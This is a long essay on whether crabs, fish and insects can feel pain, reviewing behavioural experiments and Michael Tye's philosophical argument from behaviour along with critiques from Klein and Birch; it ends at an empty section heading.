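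Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, tested whether crabs also take the danger outside their shells into account. They raised the voltage of the shocks step by step while some crabs had the smell of a predator in their water. Only 41 per cent of these crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent of those that smelled a harmless animal and 95 per cent of those in plain water. The crabs seem to have balanced the shock against the risk of being eaten. However, a strong dose of the harmless smell also kept crabs in their shells, so perhaps any strong smell makes a hermit crab stay put.

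Shore crabs hide in dark crevices by day. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, put them in a lit tank with one dark shelter, where they received either no shock or a shock of 6 or 12 volts. Over repeated trials, crabs became less likely to enter the shelter if the shock had been strong, and more likely to enter if the light was bright. Crabs received the shock only after entering, so a crab that hesitated at the entrance must have been relying on memory.

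Crabs' learning has limits. Elwood reports that when shore crabs could choose between a shelter that gave shocks and a safe one, they at first returned to whichever they had used before, even if it had shocked them. By the third trial, shocked crabs were more likely to switch. But when researchers offered the two shelters one at a time, the crabs grew warier of both and did not seem to tell them apart.

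Another crustacean, the crayfish, shows something like anxiety. Fossat and colleagues shocked crayfish and then put them in a cross-shaped maze with two bright arms and two dark ones. Shocked crayfish preferred the dark arms more strongly than unshocked ones did, and the preference grew with the number of shocks. The effect had almost disappeared after an hour, and drugs that relieve anxiety in people reduced it. The drugs' effect shows that crayfish and human nervous systems share some chemistry, but that chemistry could make an animal cautious without making it feel anxious.

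### Morphine and other painkillers

If an animal's response to injury comes from pain, a painkiller should reduce it. In the 1980s, Héctor Maldonado's group reported that morphine reduced the responses of mantis shrimps and a South American crab species to electric shock. Larger doses had larger effects, and naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine, reversed them. Elwood (2025), in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, recalls that these findings were central to early reviews suggesting that crustaceans might feel pain. But morphine also weakened the same crab species' escape from something the crabs saw, which involved no injury, so the drug might make crabs less responsive to everything.

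In 2011, Barr and Elwood tested whether morphine relieves pain in shore crabs or just makes them sluggish. They placed the crabs in bright light 20 times, with a dark shelter available, and shocked some of them whenever they went in. If morphine stopped crabs from feeling the shock, it should increase entries to the shelter, whereas if it made them sluggish, it should reduce entries. Crabs given morphine mostly did not walk, and they stayed out of the shelter whether or not it gave shocks. After about ten trials the drug wore off and the crabs began to enter. The shocks then made crabs slower to go in and more likely to come out, but morphine had no influence on either response.

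Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acetic acid into one of a crab's legs. The crab rubbed that leg, held it off the floor and sometimes shed it, and morphine did not reduce any of this. The rubbing is some evidence for pain, because the crab directs it at the injured leg. Brown crabs, which people commonly eat, similarly guard the wound after someone twists off a claw, as happens in some fisheries.

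Elwood admits that if morphine had worked, researchers would have claimed this as support for crab pain, so its failure must count at least slightly against the hypothesis. He replies that crabs may regulate pain through some chemical system that morphine does not affect. This is possible, since snails reduce their response to heat through steroids, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test with drugs.

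Barr and colleagues reported in 2008 that glass prawns rubbed and groomed an antenna after the researchers brushed it with acid or caustic soda, and did so less if they had first received benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. Two years later, Puri and Faulkes tried similar chemicals on two species of shrimp and one of crayfish and found no increase in rubbing or grooming.

Elwood, who worked on the original study, thinks the second one did not truly replicate it. Puri and Faulkes had 17 to 24 animals in each analysis, compared with 144 prawns in the first study, and they used different statistical tests and a different acid. A small sample could easily miss a real effect. The choice of acid explains less of the difference in results, because both teams also used caustic soda. The response may exist in only some crustaceans, and a larger experiment on the same species would help to show which.

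In 2026 a team that included Lynne Sneddon tested painkillers on Norway lobsters, which are sold as scampi or langoustines. The University of Gothenburg reports that lobsters given an electric shock tried to escape by rapidly flipping their tails, and that aspirin or the local anaesthetic lidocaine reduced or stopped the flipping. The news site Chip Chick reports that the team tested 105 lobsters and that the shock lasted ten seconds. Sneddon thinks the result shows how similarly lobsters and people function.

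This is good evidence that the drugs work on lobsters' nerves, and it may help people handle lobsters humanely. It is weaker evidence that lobsters feel pain. Lidocaine stops nerves from carrying signals, so it would suppress a reflex whether or not the animal felt anything. When Barr's team studied prawns, they classed tail-flicking as probably a reflex and based their case for pain on the prawns' rubbing and grooming.

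An injured animal choosing to take a painkiller would be stronger evidence of pain. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* reports a test of this. Some foraging bees wore a clip that kept pinching one leg, and others were missing a foot. Each bee could drink plain sugar water or sugar water containing morphine. The pinched bees took no more morphine than uninjured bees. The bees with a missing foot drank more of both solutions but did not prefer the morphine solution more than uninjured bees did. The results therefore do not support the claim that bees feel pain, though a bee in pain would also fail the test if morphine did not relieve the pain or if the bee did not connect the relief with the drink.

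### Trout, and whether pain needs a cortex

Sneddon had earlier led the best-known experiments on fish. She and her colleagues injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout. The fish beat their gill covers faster and took longer to start feeding again. Some rocked from side to side or rubbed their lips on the gravel or the tank wall, and a painkiller reduced this behaviour. *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* discusses these findings alongside the sceptical interpretation that an injury triggers built-in defensive movements without the fish being aware of anything. Rubbing a sore lip could be such a movement. The delay in feeding is harder to explain this way because the injury affected an unrelated activity, but an unfelt change in the fish's state could still suppress its appetite. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* notes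 that fish can also learn quickly to avoid a harmful stimulus.

The neuroscientist Brian Key thinks that no behaviour could show that fish feel pain, because they have the wrong kind of brain. His argument, in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), is roughly this:

1. Humans feel pain only because of activity in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.
2. The cortex can do this because of its structure. Its neurons lie in layers and form dense local circuits, and long-range connections link its regions.
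3. Fish have no cortex, and no other part of their brain has this structure.
4. So fish do not feel pain.

Researchers who share Merker's view that consciousness arises in the midbrain reject the first step. Someone who accepts that step can still object that facts about human brains show only how humans produce pain, and that another kind of brain might produce it differently. Many scientists believe that birds are conscious, for example, though birds also lack a layered cortex. Key could answer that bird forebrains contain circuits resembling those of the cortex. But then a circuit's function is what matters, and he would need to show that nothing in a fish's brain has the same function.

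Damage signals in fish travel beyond the spinal cord and lower brain, which rules out one simple reason for doubting that fish feel pain. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* describes work by Dunlop and Laming, who pricked trout and goldfish with a pin and recorded responses in many brain regions, including the forebrain. Key can accept this finding, because his claim is about what the forebrain can do with the signals. The disagreement is therefore about which features of the human brain matter for pain, and the answer depends on disputed theories of consciousness. Key's argument is a reason to be less confident that fish feel pain, but its second step has too little independent support for the argument to prove that they don't.

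### Shaken honeybees

Anxious people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous situations. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) tested whether a frightening event makes bees do the same. They strapped honeybees into small harnesses and trained them with two blends of the same two smells. One blend came with sugar water, and the other with bitter quinine or, for some bees, a weaker sugar solution. The bees learned, imperfectly, to extend their mouthparts for the first blend and hold them back for the second.

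The researchers then shook half of the bees for a minute on a laboratory mixer, to imitate an animal breaking into the hive. Within five minutes they tested 78 shaken and 69 unshaken bees on both blends and on three new ones in between. Shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts for the bad blend and for the new blend most like it. They responded to the good blend as often as the other bees did, so the shaking had not simply reduced their appetite. In a separate group, shaking roughly halved dopamine levels in the bees' blood and cut serotonin by about two-thirds. Both chemicals also influence mood in people.

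Bateson and colleagues say that their results do not allow any claim about subjective feelings, but they argue that anyone who treats this bias as proof that a dog or a rat is anxious should treat it as proof that a honeybee is. One could accept this and conclude that the test proves less about dogs than people thought. The shaking most clearly affected the bees' response to a smell they already knew to be bad, so the results could equally mean that shaken bees were better at telling the smells apart.

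Later experimenters found that an unexpected drop of sugar has the opposite effect, making bumblebees respond more positively to ambiguous signals. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* offers a simpler explanation: a taste of sugar increases a bee's appetite, and an eager bee will try more things. Chittka and colleagues object that motivation is itself a mental state, so this only replaces one mental explanation with another. That is true only if mental states can include ones that aren't felt. A drive to feed can influence behaviour without being felt, and the question is whether bees feel anything.

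*Physically stressed bees expect less reward* (Procenko, Read and Nityananda, 2024) describes a test that separates these explanations better. Bumblebees learned that one colour meant a large reward in one chamber and another colour meant a small reward in a different chamber. When the researchers showed them an in-between colour, the bees had to choose a chamber, so a bee could not look pessimistic by doing nothing. Stressed bees were less likely than others to choose the chamber linked to the large reward, and the researchers' statistical models suggest that they expected less reward. This makes a change in expectation more plausible than a loss of appetite, though an expectation can also be unconscious.

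The evidence on insect moods comes from very few species. According to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a 2026 review, researchers have tried judgement-bias tests on only three invertebrates: honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies.

### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) adapted the hermit crab idea to insects. The researchers tested 41 bumblebees from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders, marked with one colour, always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two, marked with another colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. Each bee first foraged with every feeder at room temperature. The researchers then heated the first two feeders to 55°C, a harmful temperature, and let the bee forage again.

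When all four feeders held 40 per cent sugar, bees made half their visits to one pair before it was heated and 30 per cent afterwards, so they disliked the heat. They avoided the hot feeders less when the cool ones held weaker sugar, and mostly put up with the heat when it was much weaker. If heat had no influence on how bees weighed the sugar, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred, so the evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming.

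The bees also appeared to learn to choose a feeder before landing, using its colour or position. At the start, they landed on a feeder and left without drinking about 2.5 times per foraging trip, but by the last trip this had fallen to about 1.1. A flying bee cannot taste the sugar or feel the heat, so its brain must have combined what it remembered about both. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the pattern of choices stayed the same when the feeders were empty.

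Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is consistent with pain but is not formal proof of it. A learning system that gives each colour a single value, raising it for sugar and lowering it for heat, would produce the same choices, and it could run with or without feelings. Every bee encountered the cool feeders before the hot ones, so the passage of time could explain some of the change after heating, though it would not easily explain why the change depended on what the other feeders offered.

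### Injured antennae, thirsty bees and sensitive ants

In the 2024 study *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, researchers touched one of a bumblebee's antennae with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next two minutes, the bee groomed that antenna more than the other one, and more than bees groomed theirs after an unheated touch or no touch. The experiment directly tested the claim, which scientists had repeated for decades, that insects do not tend their injuries.

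Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues at the University of Sydney have since found the same behaviour in house crickets, which farmers raise by the million for food and animal feed. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* describes a blinded experiment, which keeps observers' expectations from influencing what they record. Each cricket experienced a hot touch, a harmless touch and no touch. Rheumatology Republic's *This is what it sounds like when crickets cry* reports that the team tested 80 adults, using a soldering iron at 65°C for the hot touch. According to Newser, crickets groomed the affected antenna twice as often after the hot touch as after the other treatments, and for about four times as long.

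The crickets groomed the heated antenna, and did so for longer than a flinch would last. But a heated antenna may keep sending signals for some time, and an insect that automatically groomed whatever part was sending them would behave the same way without feeling anything. It would help to know whether crickets stop grooming when they have something more urgent to do.

An experiment published in July 2026 looked at pleasure in bumblebees. Bumblebees repeatedly stick out their tongues after tasting something sweet, and they wipe their mouths and shake their heads after something salty or bitter. To check whether these were fixed reactions to particular chemicals, the researchers warmed a bee to 40°C until it was dehydrated, then offered it weak salt water. Macquarie University's *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* reports that the bee drank thirstily and made the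 tongue movements it would normally make for sugar, so its reaction depended on what it needed.

The team also tried to separate wanting food from liking it. Wang (2026) reports in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* that dopamine made the bees keener to find food without increasing the tongue movements, while endocannabinoids, which make eating more pleasant for mammals, increased them. Birch called this the first separation of the two kinds of motivation in bees. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs accepted that the bees were evaluating tastes flexibly but said the experiment did not show that they feel pleasure as humans understand it. His caution seems right, because even people can react to something as good without feeling any better, as the thirsty volunteers did when they drank more after happy faces they had not noticed.

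The first evidence of longer-lasting sensitivity in an ant came in November 2026, in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*. Allodynia is a painful response to something normally harmless, such as a light touch, and hyperalgesia is an exaggerated response to something that would hurt anyway. Both are symptoms of chronic pain in people. Researchers had previously studied such states in only one insect, the fruit fly. The paper acknowledges serious gaps in the evidence for insect sentience. Sensitisation alone does little to fill them, since nerves can become more sensitive without the animal feeling it.

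### A worm that makes trade-offs

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, and it makes trade-offs too. Researchers put a barrier of harmful copper or concentrated sugar between the worm and a smell that usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross if the smell is strong, the barrier is weak, or it has not eaten for some hours.

Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, explain how the worm makes this trade-off. One or two pairs of neurons detect each chemical. Attractive smells push the worm forwards, harmful chemicals push it back, and a single neuron may add up these signals to determine which way the worm moves. Hunger weakens the signal from harmful chemicals. The mechanism doesn't require the worm to represent food, danger or itself, and it can be drawn as a very simple circuit diagram.

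Brown and Birch think it is too quick to conclude either that the worm is sentient or that trade-offs are worthless as evidence, because the evidence depends on how an animal makes the trade-off. A hermit crab judges a shell by its size, weight, colour and fit, sometimes from memory, and bees associate an arbitrary colour with the value of a feeder. Nothing comparable appears to happen in the worm. They conclude that trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence of sentience, though it is far from conclusive, and that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that matter.

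This is a reasonable way to rank the experiments, but it relies on Brown and Birch's assumption that richer representations of the world make feeling more likely. A sceptic can reply that a richer unconscious process is still unconscious. Phone navigation software, for example, uses a detailed map to weigh tolls against traffic, and few people think it feels anything.

It is also unclear why pain should help with trade-offs at all. The physiologist Michel Cabanac thought that feelings act as a common currency, letting an animal compare things as different as cold and sweetness. He and a colleague showed that thirsty rats smoothly adjusted how much they drank as the sweetness of the liquid and the temperature of the tunnel leading to it changed. But intense pain also grabs attention and makes people worse at weighing options. Brown and Birch suggest that pain may drive an older and faster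 way of choosing, in which the animal acts on the stronger feeling.

### What the animals' behaviour leaves open

Together, the experiments refute the old view that crustaceans and insects respond only by reflex. Hermit crabs, shore crabs and bumblebees combine information about harm with information about shells, light or food, and some of them do it from memory. Their nervous systems must bring these signals together centrally. The evidence is strongest for the few species that researchers have studied repeatedly, and Brown and Birch warn that some of the findings still lack direct replications.

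A trade-off doesn't show that an animal feels anything. Brown and Birch list several mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. In one, the animal feels or remembers the pain and the pleasure together, and the stronger feeling decides what it does. In another, unconscious signals train habits over time through reward and punishment. Either mechanism could lead a bumblebee to the same feeder.

It may be possible to tell some of these mechanisms apart. For example, if present pain influences a bee more than remembered pain, a bee sitting on a hot feeder should demand more sugar than a bee choosing from memory. This would be only a clue, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

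The most useful experiment might be on humans. People with blindsight can show which visual tasks the brain performs without awareness, and a comparable test could show whether people can trade off harm against reward when they are unaware of the harm. Brown and Birch do not know of anyone who has tried this, and researchers have no reliable way to produce unconscious pain, if such a thing exists. If people needed awareness to make these trade-offs well, the behaviour of crabs and bees would become much stronger evidence of sentience, but if people did just as well without it, that behaviour would be weak evidence.

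## Tye: inferring consciousness from behaviour without a theory of it

In *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016), Michael Tye, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that the mere possibility that an animal feels nothing is a poor reason not to believe it has feelings. Hermit crabs and bumblebees might make all their trade-offs without feeling anything, but a friend who groans and clutches her ankle might conceivably feel nothing either. In a summary of the book, Tye explains that we can investigate which animals have experiences without a definition or theory of experience. We need only a principle for judging when the evidence justifies attributing experiences to an animal. Tye has a theory of consciousness, but his argument doesn't rely on it, so readers who reject the theory can still accept his conclusions.

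### From like effects to like causes

Tye starts from what he calls the Simple View of consciousness. As Barcellos (2025) explains in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, this view holds that a creature is conscious at a given time if and only if it is having at least one experience, and that a mental state is conscious if and only if it is an experience. The creature does not have to be aware that it is having the experience. Suppose a driver who is lost in thought steers safely round a bend. A higher-order theorist might say that the driver saw the road unconsciously, but Tye would say that the driver experienced the road without thinking about the experience. In *Are insects sentient?* (2016), he adds that a one-year-old can surely feel pain without being able to think of it as pain.

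Tye then asks why we are entitled to think that other people have minds. He doubts that we generalise from our own case, or that we literally perceive other people's feelings. In his view, we attribute feelings to people because feelings best explain what people do. He extends this reasoning to animals with Isaac Newton's rule that we should, as far as possible, assign the same causes to effects of the same kind. Newton's examples included breathing in humans and animals, and stones falling in Europe and America.

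For pain, the argument runs:

1. In humans, a harmful stimulus causes a feeling of pain, and the pain causes a characteristic pattern of behaviour.
2. Some animals respond to the same kind of stimulus with the same pattern, or a very similar one.
3. By Newton's rule, we should assign the same cause to the same effect unless we have a reason not to.
4. So we are entitled to infer that these animals feel pain, unless we have a defeater, which is a reason to believe that something incompatible with the pain explanation is producing the behaviour.

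The pattern Tye has in mind goes well beyond pulling away to include guarding an injury over time and learning to avoid whatever caused it. His example of a defeater is an autopsy that finds no brain in someone's head. However normally that person had behaved, we would conclude that someone else had been controlling the body from outside and that the person had felt nothing.

The first step assumes that experiences affect behaviour, and that the same experience tends to have the same effects in different creatures. Someone who thinks feelings don't affect behaviour will reject this step, but most scientists who study pain assume something similar.

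### How strong a conclusion the rule supports

Colin Klein explains in his review of *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* that Newton's rule gives us a reason to prefer the hypothesis that an animal feels pain to the hypothesis that it does not. The rule does not prove that any animal is conscious, and Tye allows that the preference may fall short of full belief. He also treats our entitlement to this preference as basic, meaning that it needs no further argument.

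Klein finds it hard to see how these claims fit together. He asks whether a defeater gives us a reason to think that the animal feels nothing, or only returns us to having no opinion. The autopsy gives us a reason to think there were no feelings, because a missing brain is excellent evidence of that. But suppose someone's reason for believing that crabs feel pain is that morphine calms them. If she learns that morphine makes crabs sluggish, she loses that reason, but she hasn't learned that crabs feel nothing. A critic needs the stronger kind of defeater to support treating crabs as unfeeling, since the weaker kind supports only agnosticism.

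### Whether a missing cortex defeats the inference

The defeater Tye discusses at most length is that fish lack a neocortex, the layered part of the cortex. Brian Key argues from this that fish feel no pain. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), he suggests that people readily attribute their own feelings to animals that react to harm as they do. He regards this as anthropomorphism, but Tye thinks it can be a reasonable inference.

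Tye's general reply is that a difference in the nerve mechanisms behind a behaviour is not, by itself, a reason to reject a psychological explanation of it. He also cites evidence from children born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing. Birch (2020) describes this evidence in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. Merker, who traces consciousness to the midbrain, interviewed the carers of many such children and analysed thousands of the carers' emails. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise objects and people, and appeared to respond emotionally to familiar people such as their siblings. If these children have experiences, humans can be conscious with almost no cortex, so the fact that fish lack a cortex is a weak reason for denying that they are conscious.

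Klein finds this reasonably persuasive but notes that it is controversial. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in a commentary on Key, also argues that human feelings do not depend only on the cortex. But children with hydranencephaly vary in how much cortex they have left, and critics of Merker suggest that the remaining tissue produces whatever consciousness they have. Critics also point out that people with blindsight lose visual experience even though their midbrain is intact, which suggests that visual experience, at least, depends on the cortex.

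The evidence from these children is also behavioural, because they cannot say what they feel. Anyone who doubts that behaviour shows feeling in a trout could doubt it in these children too. Few people would, which gives Tye's argument some support, but a critic can reply that the children are human and have human brains.

Research on rats complicates Tye's argument further. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* reviews studies of rats whose cortex researchers had removed or damaged, and concludes that many behaviours that look conscious do not depend on the cortex. One possible explanation is that consciousness depends on different mechanisms in rats and humans, which would help Tye. Another is that rats, unlike humans, do not use conscious experience to guide these behaviours. That would weaken his argument, because the same behaviour would then have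 different causes in two fairly closely related mammals.

Bees and crabs differ from humans far more than fish do. A bee has about a million neurons and a human about 100 billion. Tye grants that this difference might affect whether a creature feels anything. But he argues that since crabs produce the complex behaviour despite having fewer neurons, we have no reason to think it has a different cause in them.

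### Tye's verdicts

Tye applies the rule to one group of animals after another. In the table, "favours" means that he thinks it more reasonable to believe the claim than to deny it.

| Group | Tye's verdict |
|---|---|
| Fish | Favours consciousness, including pain |
| Birds and lizards | Favours consciousness |
| Hermit crabs | Favours pain |
| Honeybees | Favours emotional experiences such as anxiety |
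| Insects in general | Doubts that they feel pain |
| Caterpillars | Doubtful |
| Plants and protozoa | Not conscious |
| Some sufficiently complex future robots | Favours consciousness |

Tye's verdict on honeybees relies on the pessimistic bias that Bateson and colleagues found in shaken bees. They were cautious about calling it a feeling, and he sees no reason for that caution. But his argument depends on a complex pattern of behaviour, and a single bias shown in one test is a small part of how anxious people behave.

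Tye doubts that insects in general feel pain because of observations that biologists reviewed in 1984. Tsetse flies feed even when half dissected, and locusts have gone on eating while mantises were eating them. In 2016 Tye added that insects do not protect injured parts of their bodies. The later finding that bumblebees and house crickets groom a heated antenna should, by his method, make him less confident that these species feel no pain. An advantage of his method is that new evidence can change its conclusions, but they also depend on what experimenters have looked for.

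### Porphyry and killing for pleasure

Tye draws an ethical conclusion in the last chapter, using an argument he takes from Porphyry, a Neoplatonist philosopher of the third century:

1. It is unjust to destroy sentient beings merely for luxury or the enjoyment of pleasure.
2. Many of the animals people eat are sentient.
3. People today can live well without eating animals, so eating them is a luxury.
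4. So it is unjust to kill these animals for food.

The third step is clearly false for some people, such as those with no other adequate source of food. The first step is easier to accept because it does not require animals to matter as much as humans. But it assumes that a painless death can wrong an animal, which Bentham would have disputed. Marechal (2024) finds a reason for the assumption in Porphyry's *De abstinentia*. Sentience lets animals discern and pursue what is good for their survival, so others can frustrate their strivings, and animals, unlike plants, can therefore suffer injustice. Porphyry also had religious reasons. According to a Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2026) article on a recent book about him, he wanted people to become more like God and so escape the evils of embodied life. Tye uses the principle without this background.

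The conclusion about killing is also less certain than Tye's argument makes it seem. Newton's rule only justifies preferring the second step, so he needs a further principle about killing animals that are probably, but not certainly, sentient.

Klein admires the argument but observes that farming kills huge numbers of insects, so even strict vegans cause many deaths if insects are conscious. Porphyry's principle might still distinguish between deaths that are a side effect of growing necessary food and deaths for the sake of a pleasant meal. Tye holds that human interests will always get greater consideration when they conflict with those of animals, though this does not justify mistreating animals. A reviewer for The Philosophers' Magazine thinks this too simple, and blames Tye's neglect of current debates in animal ethics.

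### The opposite default

Both reviewers complain that Tye does not discuss Morgan's canon, a principle that has influenced the study of animal behaviour for more than a century. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should not explain an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by a lower one. If a simple defensive circuit explains why a mouse freezes, for example, we should not say that the mouse is thinking about a cat. Klein regards the canon as the reverse of Newton's rule, since its followers withhold consciousness unless there is good reason to attribute it, while Tye attributes it unless there is good reason not to.

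Morgan reasoned much as Tye does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animal consciousness describes his "double inductive" method, in which he inferred from his own mind to the minds of other people, and from them to animals that behave similarly. He added the canon to correct the human tendency to see animals as too like ourselves. Margaret Floy Washburn, who wrote an influential American textbook on animal psychology in 1908, took the canon to mean that we should prefer simple conscious states to complex ones, and did not use it to deny that animals are conscious. It is also unclear whether feeling pain is a "higher" faculty.

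Klein thinks the canon has held back the study of animals, but he expects many of its supporters to count consciousness as a higher process. If they have a general reason to deny that animals are conscious, one more behaviour will not change their minds. When Adam writhes on the ground holding his ankle, we already have many reasons to think that he can have experiences, so we use his behaviour only to work out which one he is having. With a crab, we have to use the same sort of behaviour to establish that it has experiences at all.

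Tye's defence is that it would be ad hoc to suppose that crabs have something that looks and works like pain but is not pain. Both sides are appealing to simplicity. Followers of the canon want to keep each animal's mind simple, while Tye wants to limit the number of causes for similar behaviour. The choice between them depends partly on ancestry. Humans and dogs probably inherited their reactions to injury from a common ancestor, which makes a shared cause likely. Crabs are much more distant relatives, and much of the complex behaviour they share with us may have evolved separately, perhaps with different mechanisms behind it. Newton's rule is therefore more convincing for mammals than for crabs.

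### What counts as the same behaviour

To use Newton's rule, we have to decide when two creatures are doing the same thing. A person nursing a sprained wrist and a crab covering a wound with its claw make different movements. Tye thinks we can describe both in terms that ignore the differences between their bodies, such as protecting an injured part.

Klein is not so sure, and gives the example of insects that tear off a leg to escape a trap. An insect's hard outer covering does not regrow, Klein points out, so the insect has no incentive to preserve a badly damaged leg. Its apparent indifference to the injury may reflect how insects are built more than what they feel. This objection also weakens Tye's own reasons for doubting that insects feel pain.

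Whether an animal behaves as we do also depends on how we describe the behaviour. A paramecium does what we do if the description is "moves away from harm", but a dog doesn't if it is "rubs the sore place with a hand". Tye needs a description between these two. He can't find it just by watching animals, because he has to judge which features of the behaviour pain explains in humans.

### Behaviour that does not need awareness

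Some human behaviour does not come from conscious experience, which threatens the first step of Tye's argument. Carruthers (2017), in *The problem of animal consciousness*, gives as examples habits, sleepwalking, responses to things we are not attending to, and the visual control of movements, such as shaping the hand to grasp a cup. If an animal's behaviour resembles these, Newton's rule implies that we should infer an unconscious cause.

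Barcellos calls the resulting problem the "Carruthers-Dawkins Challenge". Tye tends to treat all perception as conscious, as he does with the inattentive driver, so he cannot separate behaviour caused by conscious perception from behaviour caused by unconscious perception. If he uses a theory of consciousness to separate them, he gives up his neutrality, but if he does not separate them, he will sometimes attribute consciousness to animals that are acting on unconscious perceptions.

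Tye accepts that some mental processing is unconscious. People can respond to a picture without noticing it if experimenters mask it by quickly covering it with another. If the timing is slightly different, people see the picture and behave very differently. Tye thinks consciousness is the obvious explanation of the difference, and that crabs and bees behave more like people who are aware of a stimulus than like people who are not. He adds that humans who think unconsciously are also conscious creatures, so their unconscious thinking is a poor guide to a creature that has no experiences.

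This answers part of the challenge, because experimenters can use people's reports to compare their behaviour with and without awareness, without having to know what consciousness is. But Tye needs results from such comparisons for the behaviours he relies on. There seem to be none yet for trade-offs between harm and reward, so it is too early to say that hermit crabs' trade-offs resemble conscious human behaviour.

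### Choosing defeaters without a theory

Birch's main objection concerns defeaters. Rats' spinal cords can learn to avoid a harmful stimulus after researchers have disconnected them from the brain, and the worm *C. elegans* can also learn to avoid things. People often avoid things because they remember a bad experience, so an uncritical user of Newton's rule would conclude that a severed spinal cord has experiences. Birch does not claim to know that it has none, but he thinks it would be credulous to conclude that it does without further evidence. Tye has to say that something about the spinal cord defeats the inference, and explain why nothing about a bee or a crab does.

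According to Birch, Tye's discussion of the cortex seems to rely on the principle that we can show that the lack of a brain structure is not a defeater for attributing consciousness by finding humans who lack it and still have experiences. But good evidence that humans can be conscious without a cortex would also support a theory that places consciousness below the cortex, and we could then apply that theory to animals directly. Without such evidence, Tye's argument about fish is as insecure as the theory.

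This principle does not help with insects or crabs, because no human has a brain at all similar to theirs. Tye observes that insect and mammal brains have significant features in common, so he finds no immediate defeater. But the brains also differ enormously, and to decide whether the similarities matter more than the differences, we need a view about which features of a brain are important for consciousness.

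Klein makes a similar complaint about plants and protozoa. Tye excludes them because they lack nervous systems and are not complex enough to behave flexibly. Sceptics have long made similar claims about insects, and in 2016 researchers reported that pea plants can learn by association. Klein doubts that this shows plants are conscious, but thinks Tye has left himself no good way to explain why it wouldn't.

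These objections are less damaging when the animal resembles us. We can see that a dog's nervous system is similar to a human's without a theory of consciousness. Tye's method works worst for crabs and bees, the cases where people disagree most and most need an answer.

### Theory-heavy, theory-neutral and theory-light

Birch describes Tye's method as theory-neutral, because Tye tries to settle which animals are conscious before choosing a theory. The theory-heavy alternative, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended in 1995, is to develop a complete theory of human consciousness first and then check which animals satisfy it. Birch rejects this alternative because of what he calls the dilemma of demandingness.

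Global workspace theory illustrates one half of the dilemma. There is good evidence for the theory in healthy adults, but no other animal has the full set of human systems that receive the broadcast information. Researchers could require fewer of these systems, leaving out speech, or speech and the ability to think about other minds, but they cannot work out from the human evidence how much they can leave out. To find out, they would already need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious.

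The conditions of Merker's midbrain theory are much easier to meet, and perhaps even insects meet them. But the evidence for the theory comes from people who cannot report their experiences, such as children with hydranencephaly and patients still waking from an anaesthetic. As theorists loosen the conditions to include more animals, they have weaker evidence that meeting them is enough for consciousness.

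Birch's own theory-light approach starts from one modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis. It holds that, all else being equal, conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to use on that stimulus than unconscious perception does. Scientists who disagree about what consciousness is can still accept this, study people to find which abilities belong to the cluster, and then look for those abilities in animals.

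### The abilities that awareness helps

One of Birch's candidates is trace conditioning, learning that one event follows another after a gap. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and, about a second later, felt a puff of air on the eye. They learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. When the tone and the puff overlapped, even distracted people learned to blink. Other researchers have replicated the finding about the gap but disagree about whether learning without a gap also requires awareness.

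Another candidate is rapid reversal learning. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads that predicted where a target would appear, then reversed the relationship. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials, but people shown masked arrowheads did not.

Birch also suggests learning across the senses, but the evidence is mixed. Watching a speaker's lips can change which speech sound people hear, an illusion called the McGurk effect, and one experiment found that it vanished when people were not aware of seeing the lips. A later experiment seemed to show that people can link sights and sounds without being aware of either, though some participants may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a word.

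Finding one of these abilities in an animal would be weak evidence that it is conscious, because an animal might have the ability without being conscious. Birch therefore proposes to mask stimuli for animals as well. If masking a smell stopped a bee from using any of the abilities in the cluster but left its simpler learning intact, the bee would show the same pattern as humans. Since bees cannot report what they perceive, this pattern would have to be evidence both that the masking worked and that the abilities depend on consciousness.

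Bees show part of the cluster. Honeybees can learn that a smell predicts sugar about five seconds later, though nobody had shown that they learn the length of the gap, which requires awareness in humans. In a separate experiment, bumblebees that received sugar at intervals of 6, 12 or 36 seconds waited longer before sticking out their tongues when the interval was longer. Bees quickly adjust when two colours swap meanings. Bumblebees trained to prefer a cross-shaped pattern of scent also prefer a cross when they see one. In 2020 Birch still thought that a strong case for bee consciousness was some way off, mainly because nobody had tested whether masking affects these abilities in bees.

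### Objections to the theory-light approach

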